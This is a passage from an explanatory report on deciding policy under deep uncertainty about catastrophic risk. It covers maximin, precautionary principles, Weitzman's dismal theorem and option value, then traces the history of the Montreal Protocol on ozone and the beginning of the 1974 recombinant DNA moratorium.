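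Phillips-Robins recommends distrusting the estimates that go into the calculation. Most programmes have modest effects, so an estimate that a programme will save billions of lives is probably wrong if the evidence is thin, and an analyst should give it little weight. In some statistical models, a project's expected value even falls as its claimed benefit rises. Very low estimates of risk deserve suspicion too, since the argument behind a one-in-a-billion figure may be mistaken. Phillips-Robins therefore wants officials to calculate the numbers but also to give a plausible case for the policy in words.

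### Is there such a thing as an unknowable probability?

A more basic objection is that the calculation needs a probability, and for some events nobody can give one. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply this to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots", and conclude that people can discuss these only through stories.

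The objection is more persuasive when an estimate depends on a long chain of other estimates. To predict the economic damage from climate change, researchers have to forecast emissions, then the climate's response, then the effect of the new climate on health and growth, and any of these forecasts may be badly wrong. The philosopher Jon Elster said that one could surely get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked whether anyone would consider acting on that number.

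Milton Friedman replied that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Phillips-Robins gives the example of New Yorkers who say nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow but still take the subway to work, so they must think the chance is very small.

The Dutch book argument tries to show that refusing to use probabilities is irrational. Imagine a woman who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a technology proves dangerous, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it proves safe. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. To rule out guaranteed losses like this, her prices have to obey the rules of probability, which require the chances of "dangerous" and "safe" to add up to one.

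The argument's weak point is its assumption that she must always be willing to take one side of a bet. She could instead buy the "dangerous" ticket only below 1 cent, sell it only above 10 cents, and refuse to trade in between. Nobody can exploit her at those prices, and they don't imply any one probability. Phillips-Robins answers that officials don't have this option. They can decline a bet, but doing nothing about a hazard is also a decision, and society will be worse off if it is the wrong one.

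That is true, but a forced choice reveals very little about what the person choosing believes. An official who rejects the rule in the example acts as if the chance of danger were below 1.5 percent, the level at which the expected loss equals the cost of 15. She might believe the chance is 1 percent or one in a billion, or she might have no idea and be hoping for the best. Friedman's argument shows that choices can be described with probabilities, but not that anyone has good evidence for those probabilities.

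People's choices do not always fit a single probability. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes a well-known experiment with two urns. One contains equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the known urn when betting on drawing a red ball, which suggests that they think fewer than half the balls in the other urn are red. But they also prefer the known urn when betting on blue, and red and blue cannot each make up less than half of the balls in the unknown urn. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

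Avoiding bets with unknown odds looks like a mistake in the laboratory, where the experimenter guarantees the rules. Farber thinks it can be sensible elsewhere. If two models of a hazard produce completely different results, probably nobody understands the hazard, and the truth may be something neither model includes.

Phillips-Robins's claim that deep uncertainty is incoherent as a concept for practical policy seems too strong. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that probabilities people are forced to state have no credible basis. Phillips-Robins replies that intuitions are subject to the same biases as numerical estimates, and that officials can improve their estimates as they learn. This reply works well for floods and drug trials but less well for events that have never happened, since forecasters get no results to learn from.

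But the sceptics often ask for more precision than a decision needs. Suppose experts cannot agree whether the chance of danger is 3 percent or 30 percent. Both are above the 1.5 percent threshold, so if the only choice is between regulating now and never regulating, the disagreement doesn't change the decision. Deep uncertainty is a serious problem when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

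### Planning for the worst case

One way to decide without probabilities is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In the example, the worst result is a cost of 15 with regulation and a loss of 1,000 without it, so the maximin choice is to regulate. The choice would be the same if regulation cost 900, or if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

Economists widely reject maximin as too extreme. Phillips-Robins imagines a regulator considering a heart drug that will most likely save thousands of lives. Experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem that would harm millions of people. Under maximin, the regulator must refuse the drug.

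The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), never recommended it for cases like that. He was asking which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, and he thought maximin was reasonable only under three conditions:

- The people choosing have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
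- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), and added that the outcomes must be realistic. The heart drug doesn't meet the conditions, because experts have estimated the probability and patients care a great deal about the lives the drug would save. Restricting maximin to cases that meet the conditions keeps it from forbidding everything that could conceivably cause a disaster.

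Phillips-Robins objects that a plausibility requirement still depends on probabilities. People might tolerate a 0.01 percent risk of a nuclear plant accident but not a 0.001 percent risk that a new pathogen will escape from a laboratory, so the cut-off has to vary with the hazard, and setting it requires probabilities. This is a fair criticism of any fixed cut-off. But people can sometimes judge from evidence about a danger's mechanism that it is realistic, without claiming to know how likely it is, as the European judges did with antibiotic resistance in the Pfizer case.

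The condition that people care little about the gains they give up is the harder one to meet. If a technology might cure major diseases, few people will be indifferent to losing it, and then maximin does not apply even if the worst case is terrible. Maximin fits best when caution gives up little. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, nevertheless recommends it for AI. Maximin also gives no way to choose between options that all leave some chance of the worst outcome. This is normal with pandemics, where vaccines, surveillance and stockpiles all help but none of them rules out a disaster.

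Philosophers also disagree about the foundations of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk supports worst-case reasoning better than aversion to ambiguity does. If so, it could be reasonable to give bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known, and Rawls's condition about missing probabilities would matter less than it seems.

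Softer rules give extra weight to the worst case but still count other outcomes. One that Farber discusses, α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. Suppose one model predicts $10 billion of harm from a technology and another predicts $1 billion, and nobody knows which is right. A cautious official who puts a weight of 0.7 on the worse model would treat the harm as $7.3 billion (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1) and accept a fully effective rule costing up to that much. Because the method also counts the best case, it can protect a valuable technology from excessive caution. Its weakness is that the weight expresses how pessimistic the official is, so two officials with the same evidence can choose different weights without either making an error.

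### Sunstein's two principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the precautionary principle. Like Manson, he objects that precautions carry risks of their own, so a strict version of the principle can forbid every option. Research on dangerous pathogens, for example, might cause the next pandemic or help stop it.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed two narrower versions of the precautionary principle for hazards that he thinks call for special care. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when regulators know little about the size and likelihood of a harm that can't be undone. They should then pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares at a fixed price. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst scenarios.

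Farber explains that the catastrophe principle comes in several strengths. The mildest form requires regulators to do no more than consider very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger form requires them to add a margin of safety, like insurance, with its size depending on its cost. The strongest form requires them to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it, though Sunstein recommended this only sometimes. More recently, he has endorsed maximin for certain catastrophic risks, with limits to keep its use sensible.

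The insurance version withstands his own objection fairly well. A buyer of insurance compares the premium with the protection, and regulators can count any new dangers that the precaution creates as part of the premium. If a rule's worst effect is a bounded expense, as in the example, the principle does not paralyze regulators, because only going without the rule can end in catastrophe. If both options could end in catastrophe, as with pathogen research, the principle requires regulators to examine both dangers but does not establish which is worse. To judge that, they need evidence and probably some rough numbers.

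### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that, under certain assumptions, the usual calculation of how much a society should be willing to pay for catastrophe insurance gives no upper limit. He called this the dismal theorem.

The answer depends on whether the probability distribution has thin or fat tails, the tails being its extreme ends. Human height has thin tails, so men over eight feet tall are extremely rare and nobody has ever reached nine. Share prices have fat tails. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly fall in the S&P 500 index of American shares between 1871 and 2021 was 26.4 percent. If monthly price changes had kept the same average and spread but followed a thin-tailed distribution like that of height, the largest fall would have been about 15 percent.

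Weitzman recognized that ignorance can itself produce a fat tail. Even if a hazard has thin tails, scientists must estimate its spread from a limited number of observations, and very few of those are of catastrophes. They must therefore allow for a true spread much larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads makes extreme outcomes more likely than under any single thin-tailed estimate.

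If each disaster in an endless series is ten times worse than the one before and twenty times less likely, it adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. The losses in Weitzman's model always eventually follow the second pattern. Economists assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, so for outcomes closer and closer to ruin, the value of each remaining unit of consumption rises faster than the probability of the outcome falls. The calculation then implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to protect the future.

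The theorem applies only if the possible loss has no known limit. It would not apply if people knew in advance that a hazard could destroy at most a tenth of the economy. One obvious repair is to set a limit, and Phillips-Robins points out that nothing can be worse than extinction, which is not infinitely bad. Weitzman expected this answer and used a limit himself. He compared society's survival with the value people place on their own lives and arrived at a floor for consumption of about 1 percent of its present level, or 0.1 percent if civilisation is worth ten times as much. A floor removes the infinity, but under his assumptions, moving from the higher floor to the lower one multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption in the worst case by 100. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of floor, and nobody knows how to make that choice.

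The economist William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate-economy models, accepted Weitzman's mathematics but argued that its conditions rarely hold. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) considers an asteroid that a society could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions without a floor, the society would pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus found this unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive.

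He also showed that fat tails make the expected loss infinite only if they are very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. To check whether either condition holds, he collected economic records from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were common, and output fell by more than half in about 1 percent of the country-years. But the frequency of declines dropped fast enough with their size that the expected loss would be finite unless people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed.

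The two men also disagreed about climate science. Weitzman suggested a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, though he called these figures "unbelievably crude". He derived them partly by averaging the extreme values from 22 studies. Nordhaus replied that this is the wrong way to combine studies, because it gives a tiny sample as much influence as a huge one. He also argued, using 400,000 years of Antarctic ice records, that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming.

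Nordhaus is probably right about the infinity, which depends on assumptions that few people would accept if they saw the asteroid example first. His evidence for a limit is weaker. Weitzman had already argued that even a firm limit on temperature would not limit the damage, because nobody knows what a world 12°C warmer would be like. The 188 countries suffered their disasters while most of the world economy still worked and trade and aid were available, so their history is little evidence about a collapse that happens everywhere at once.

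Nordhaus also makes a point more useful to regulators, which is that the theorem describes how bad a hazard is, while policy depends on how much of the hazard a measure would remove. If no available measure could stop the very worst asteroids, their possibility should not affect the choice between measures. He illustrated a practical check with a building code for an earthquake zone. Officials might first plan for earthquakes that happen once in a hundred years and keep buildings 100 metres from a fault, then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the recommended distance stops growing, they have an answer. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the calculation has no stable answer, and officials should not present it as if it had one.

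Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars of his approach. He and Nordhaus largely agree on those ideas, as Nordhaus also concluded that rare catastrophes sometimes matter enormously and need careful attention.

### The value of waiting

So far the government in the example has had to choose between regulating now and never regulating. In practice it can usually wait and learn more. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this possibility changes the calculation when a decision is irreversible. A government that builds over a wild valley cannot undo this if it later learns that the valley was precious, but one that leaves the valley alone can still build on it next year. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, usually called option value, which a simple comparison of averages leaves out.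 Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm rests on this idea.

Option value, the value of keeping choices open, can support precaution because a catastrophe is irreversible, but it can also support delay because much of the money spent on prevention can't be recovered. Which reason matters more depends on how quickly the danger arrives.

Suppose that research will reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous. If it is safe, waiting costs nothing. If it is dangerous, there is a probability *q* that the harm becomes irreversible before the research is finished, in which case the full 1,000 is lost. Otherwise the government learns the truth in time and pays 15 for the rule. The expected cost of waiting is

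0.02 × [1,000*q* + 15(1 − *q*)].

If *q*, the chance of being too late, is zero, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3, compared with 15 for regulating now. Most of the difference comes from the 98 percent chance that the rule will turn out to be unnecessary. The expected cost of waiting rises to about 10 when *q* is one half, and exceeds that of regulating now only when *q* reaches about 0.75.

The apparently strong case for waiting depends on the 2 percent figure. At 5 percent, waiting stops being the better choice once *q* passes 0.29, and at 10 percent once it passes 0.14. The experts whose estimates ranged from 3 to 30 percent could agree that regulating now was better than never regulating, but they might not agree on whether to wait.

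The calculation also assumes that the research cannot fail. Suppose instead that the research has a chance *d* of detecting a real danger, given that there is still time to act. If it finds nothing, the government does nothing. The expected cost of waiting is then 20 − 19.7 × *d* × (1 − *q*), which gives the figures below. Regulating now still costs 15.

| Chance that research detects a real danger | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.75 |
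|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.2 | 10.2 | 15.1 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 50% | 10.2 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |

If research misses half of all real dangers, waiting loses its advantage when *q* is just under one half. If it detects only a fifth of them, waiting is never worthwhile, even when there is no hurry. A negative result then lowers the chance of danger only from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, still above the 1.5 percent threshold. The government should regulate whatever the study finds, so it gains nothing by waiting.

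The best choice may be a low-cost process rule, such as a duty to test the technology and report the results. In the middle of the table, where research detects half of all real dangers and *q* is also one half, waiting has an expected cost of 15.1, almost the same as regulating now. A duty that costs 1 might give researchers better data sooner, raising their chance of detecting a real danger to 90 percent and lowering the chance of being too late to 30 percent. The expected cost would then fall to 8.6, including the duty itself. The duty could cost up to 7.4 and still be better than regulating fully or waiting without it.

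These improvements are assumptions, and a reporting duty that produces paperwork but no useful evidence would only add costs. The government also has to be able to use what it learns. If the legislature needs three years to pass a law after the danger becomes clear, that delay counts towards *q* as much as any delay in the laboratory. A trigger agreed in advance can shorten it.

The White House budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, which Farber quotes, advised agencies to consider "additional research prior to rulemaking" when uncertainty significantly affected the conclusion. In the example, this is good advice if the danger develops slowly and the research is reliable. But for many new technologies, companies hold the information that researchers need, so an agency may have to make a rule to get the research done.

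## Why was the ozone layer protected before the science was settled?

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. In September 1987 governments signed a treaty to halve their use of the main chemicals suspected of destroying it. Scientists had not yet confirmed any worldwide loss of ozone, and they were still arguing about the cause of a large seasonal loss over Antarctica. The treaty's success has made it the standard example of regulating a global danger early.

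### A theory without observed damage

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) hardly react with anything, don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them as propellants in spray cans and as coolants in refrigerators. By the early 1970s the amount in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever produced, which suggested that nothing near the ground was removing them. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published an explanation of what would happen to them:

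1. CFCs barely dissolve in water, and the sunlight in the lower atmosphere cannot break them apart, so they slowly drift upwards.
2. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, stronger ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom (Cl) from the molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes loose again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

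The chlorine atom can then destroy another ozone molecule. Eventually it reacts with a gas such as methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, although a further reaction can release the chlorine again. *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an article published at the time in the magazine Resources, estimated that each chlorine molecule destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

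The mechanism was credible, but nobody had observed any damage. From laboratory measurements and calculations, Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, and that steady production would raise their concentration to 10 to 30 times the level at the time. They also warned that, because the gases rise so slowly, any effect on ozone would keep growing for some time after people noticed it. A government that waited for visible damage would therefore have to accept further damage.

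Their calculations covered only reactions between gases in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains most of the ozone. They acknowledged that scientists knew almost nothing about reactions on the surfaces of particles there, and these reactions turned out to matter a great deal.

### The Academy advises a short wait

On September 13, 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government, released two reports on the theory. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (Kaufman, 1977) summarised their findings. If industry kept releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate, the atmosphere would eventually lose about 7 percent of its ozone, with half of that loss in the first 50 years or so. The true figure could be roughly three times higher or lower, a range that Resources gave as 2 to 20 percent. Measurements of the ozone layer could not yet settle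 the matter, because the expected loss so far was only 0.5 percent and natural swings were as large as 5 percent in either direction.

The Academy's committee thought that some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but it recommended taking up to two more years for research first. Its reasoning resembled the waiting example in the previous section. Delaying a halving of emissions from 1977 to 1979 would increase the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of one percent, and might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year after more than a century. Meanwhile, measurements already under way would probably reduce the uncertainty considerably. The committee also asked for informative labels on products and wanted the government to have the legal powers ready, so that a later decision would not have to wait for a new law.

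This was good advice if the loss built up as slowly as the models implied. But the models had left out a faster process, and the committee could not estimate how much harm delay would cause in that case.

### Spray cans first

US agencies began to act within weeks. The Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on CFC propellants in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. EPA announced a phase-out of non-essential uses under its control, mainly in pesticides, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed to write rules for products such as household cleaners. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious.

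The timing of the ban was close to what the Academy had advised, although the agencies appear to have ignored the Academy. They issued the main final rules in March 1978, after Congress had relaxed the standard of proof for protecting ozone. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October, a month after the Academy's two-year waiting period ended. The agencies had used that period to prepare the rules.

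Sprays were an obvious place to start. Resources reported that personal care sprays and other non-essential ones accounted for more than half of worldwide CFC releases, while home refrigerators accounted for less than 1 percent. There were alternatives to the propellants, but hydrocarbons, though cheaper, were highly flammable, and mechanical pumps could not easily produce a fine, even mist. Many consumers had also stopped buying aerosols after the bad publicity. Worldwide CFC use fell by about 15 percent between 1974 and 1975, with the entire decrease in the United States.

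DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, argued that the theory was unproven and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. But it told Congress in 1974, and repeated in newspaper advertisements the next year, that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. This pledge resembled a trigger, but it set no measurable condition and left DuPont to judge whether the evidence was credible. DuPont took more than thirteen years to act on it.

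The aerosol ban also made the issue seem much less urgent. In October 1980 EPA proposed to limit other uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes at about the same time. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents had largely offset the reduction from spray cans.

### Predictions that rose and then fell

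Research after 1976 did not steadily strengthen the case for regulation. The Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss more than doubled in 1979, then shrank in two further reports. All these estimates assume roughly constant CFC emissions.

| Academy report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent |
| 1979 | 16.5 percent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent |

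The changes came largely from new laboratory measurements of how quickly certain gases react. A single revised reaction rate could change the forecast by several percentage points, because the chlorine cycle interacts with dozens of other reactions. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a British government study considered such estimates of doubtful significance. Like the Academy, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had difficulty checking the forecasts against observations. When models predicted an eventual loss of about 15 percent, UNEP noted that about 2 percent of the ozone should already have disappeared, but that available instruments could not detect such a change.

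An official who relaxed by 1984 because the central estimate alone was reassuring would have been mistaken. The estimates assumed constant emissions, but emissions had begun to grow again, and the same models showed much larger losses if that growth continued. All the models also left out the surface reactions that Molina and Rowland had mentioned, and better measurements made the forecasts more precise without correcting this omission.

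### From Vienna to Montreal

UNEP opened treaty talks in January 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries came to favour a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its own producers room to grow. Each side had already adopted the policy it wanted the other to accept, so its own proposal would cost it little more, and neither side gave way.

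In March 1985 the governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to keep negotiating a protocol that might set them. Predictions of ozone loss were then near their lowest, and the negotiators did not know about the Antarctic hole.

Eight weeks later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. No model had predicted this. Farman's team suspected chlorine, but other scientists thought that changing winds were bringing up ozone-poor air, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that reactions on icy particles in polar clouds were turning chlorine into forms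 that attack ozone. An expedition that year found evidence to support this, but not enough to rule out the other explanations.

| Date | Event | What people knew about the Antarctic hole |
|---|---|---|
| March 22, 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs | Unknown to the negotiators |
| May 16, 1985 | Farman and his colleagues publish their measurements | Large loss, cause unknown |
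| September 16, 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, with a 50 percent cut in CFCs | Several rival explanations |
| September 30, 1987 | US scientists announce the first results of research flights into the hole | Strong evidence against chlorine |
| March 15, 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports | Panel blames man-made chlorine, and also finds losses over the northern hemisphere |
| June 29, 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC production | Cause established |

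The Montreal Protocol froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then required consumption to fall to 20 percent below that level from 1993 and 50 percent below it from 1998. It also froze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. The 50 percent cut was not based on a scientific threshold. It was a compromise between the United States, which had wanted an eventual phase-out, and the European Community, which had wanted little more than a freeze. EPA calculated that just keeping the amount of CFCs in the air from rising would have required a cut of about 85 percent.

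The aircraft had been flying while the diplomats negotiated. From August 1987, an American research team based in Punta Arenas, Chile, flew two planes into the polar air. One was a converted spy plane that measured ozone and chlorine monoxide along its path. On September 16, the day the diplomats adopted the protocol, it recorded chlorine monoxide rising sharply as it entered the hole, and ozone falling in an almost mirror-image pattern. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine destroys ozone, so winds alone could not explain the result. The team announced its findings two weeks after the treaty, too late to influence it.

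The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, then reanalysed the worldwide records. After allowing for natural variation, they found that ozone over a broad band of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel reported eleven days later, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

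Governments accepted a process rule before they knew about the ozone hole, and a substantial cut in ozone-depleting chemicals before anyone had established what caused the hole. They agreed to a complete phase-out only after the cause was known.

### A treaty designed to be revised

The 1987 limits would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under them. But the negotiators included a procedure for changing them. Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, on the basis of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and expert panels must report before each review. The parties can then "adjust" the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. If consensus fails, a qualified majority can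 decide.

This procedure made the Montreal Protocol easier to sign in 1987. Governments that doubted the science could accept a moderate cut knowing it would be reviewed, and governments that wanted deeper cuts could expect another chance in three years. The parties soon used the procedure. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Governments used that slower route in Kigali in 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

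The reviews have been thorough. For the 2026 assessment, NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, scheduled two rounds of drafts, an external review and a meeting in Geneva to examine the summary. But reviews only inform governments, which may still fail to agree. The Ozone Secretariat reported that at their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more scientific analysis of a gap between reported and observed emissions of one greenhouse gas, but reached no decision on new monitoring stations in regions with few.

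### Why early action was practical

The protocol's terms depended on officials being able to measure the chemicals it controlled. Governments could measure how many tonnes a factory made and a country imported, and scientists could check the totals against air samples. In 2018, scientists noticed that the concentration of one CFC was falling more slowly than expected from official production figures. Researchers traced much of the excess CFC to eastern China, and emissions later dropped.

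Governments also had few companies to regulate. Five firms made CFCs in the United States, and DuPont accounted for about a quarter of world output. Officials could control production at a few plants without inspecting every refrigerator. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which reduced the incentive to stay out and take over the market.

Substitutes are part of the explanation, but not all of them were ready when governments acted. They existed for most spray cans in 1976, but in 1987 the chemicals that later replaced CFCs in refrigerators were still being developed and tested for safety. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could bring alternatives to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. The treaty therefore relied on a reasonable expectation that substitutes would arrive, and it helped produce them by guaranteeing a market.

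Cost was less of an obstacle than companies had claimed. A US government analysis, which Sunstein has since emphasised, estimated that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits and cost it about $21 billion. Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths. These figures depended on uncertain forecasts into the twenty-second century, but even if the analysts had overestimated the benefits a hundredfold, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs. Few other hazards have all these advantages, and people disagree about how many of them apply to advanced AI.

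### Science, industry or the hole?

Participants and scholars disagree about what persuaded governments to agree to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that scientists and diplomats worked together to reach a precautionary agreement based on a theory. He said the Antarctic ozone hole had little influence on the bargaining, because its cause was unknown and the models used in the talks did not account for it.

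Karen Litfin, a political scientist, disagreed in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She pointed out that the available science was compatible with several policies, so how people presented it mattered. Officials at the EPA and elsewhere shifted attention from the models' changing forecasts of ozone loss to the amount of chlorine accumulating in the atmosphere, which was much easier to predict. She thought the ozone hole, though formally excluded from the talks, made delegates more willing to accept this precautionary framing.

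Parson gave more weight to scientific assessments in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In the early 1980s, each side could choose a national report that suited its position. That became harder in 1986, when about 150 scientists published an international assessment that gave a single authoritative account of what researchers knew. Parson also attributed much of the later tightening of controls to panels of technical experts, many of them from industry, who showed that users could give up CFCs faster than expected.

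Others emphasise commercial interest. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont supported international limits partly because they would create a market for expensive substitutes that it was well placed to sell. The American industry's main lobbying group endorsed a limit on growth in September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. But DuPont was still resisting deeper cuts in March 1988, which is hard to explain if it simply wanted to profit from a phase-out. Commercial interest probably explains why the industry stopped blocking a treaty better than it explains why governments wanted one.

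Governments agreed to the protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, so one popular account, in which that proof prompted the protocol, is wrong. Litfin's view could still be right, since every delegate in Montreal had heard of the hole. Benedick's account is most convincing about the formal arguments, but the delegates may have been alarmed by the hole even though they had agreed not to discuss it.

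### The recovery so far

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and adds that levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

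*Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the treaty was responsible for the recovery. It compared the pattern of ozone change across months and altitudes with the patterns that different causes produce in models. It concluded with 95 percent confidence that falling levels of ozone-depleting substances caused the recovery.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, which kept the air cold enough to form the clouds that help chlorine destroy ozone. The hole would have been even larger if chlorine levels had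 been as high as in 2000.

An exemption in the protocol is now slowing the recovery. Negotiators left out ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6 percent and shows that use of these ingredients grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That date is much later than the 2040 in the 2022 assessment, probably because it refers to chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, which will take longer to return to 1980 levels than the ozone itself.

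## Why has risky biology been governed mostly by guidelines and funding rules?

The ozone negotiators could regulate a product that a few factories made in measurable quantities. Biology is harder to control because an experiment may need only a bench, a trained researcher and a grant, and officials have to judge it before anyone knows the result. In the United States, officials have mostly relied on attaching rules to research grants, so scientists who don't take public money are often exempt. This arrangement began with a dispute over gene splicing in the 1970s. Officials later used it, with much less success, for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it now also covers a kind of organism that nobody has built.

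### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, creating what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts that colleagues feared the altered bacteria might escape and persuaded him to stop.

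The danger had a plausible mechanism, but no one was known to have been harmed. Disease-causing bacteria might acquire genes for resisting antibiotics, or harmless ones might acquire genes that cause cancer. Much of the work took place in ordinary city laboratories. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee, whose members published a letter in July 1974 asking biologists everywhere to put off certain types of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. No law required biologists to comply, but even the many who disagreed did so.

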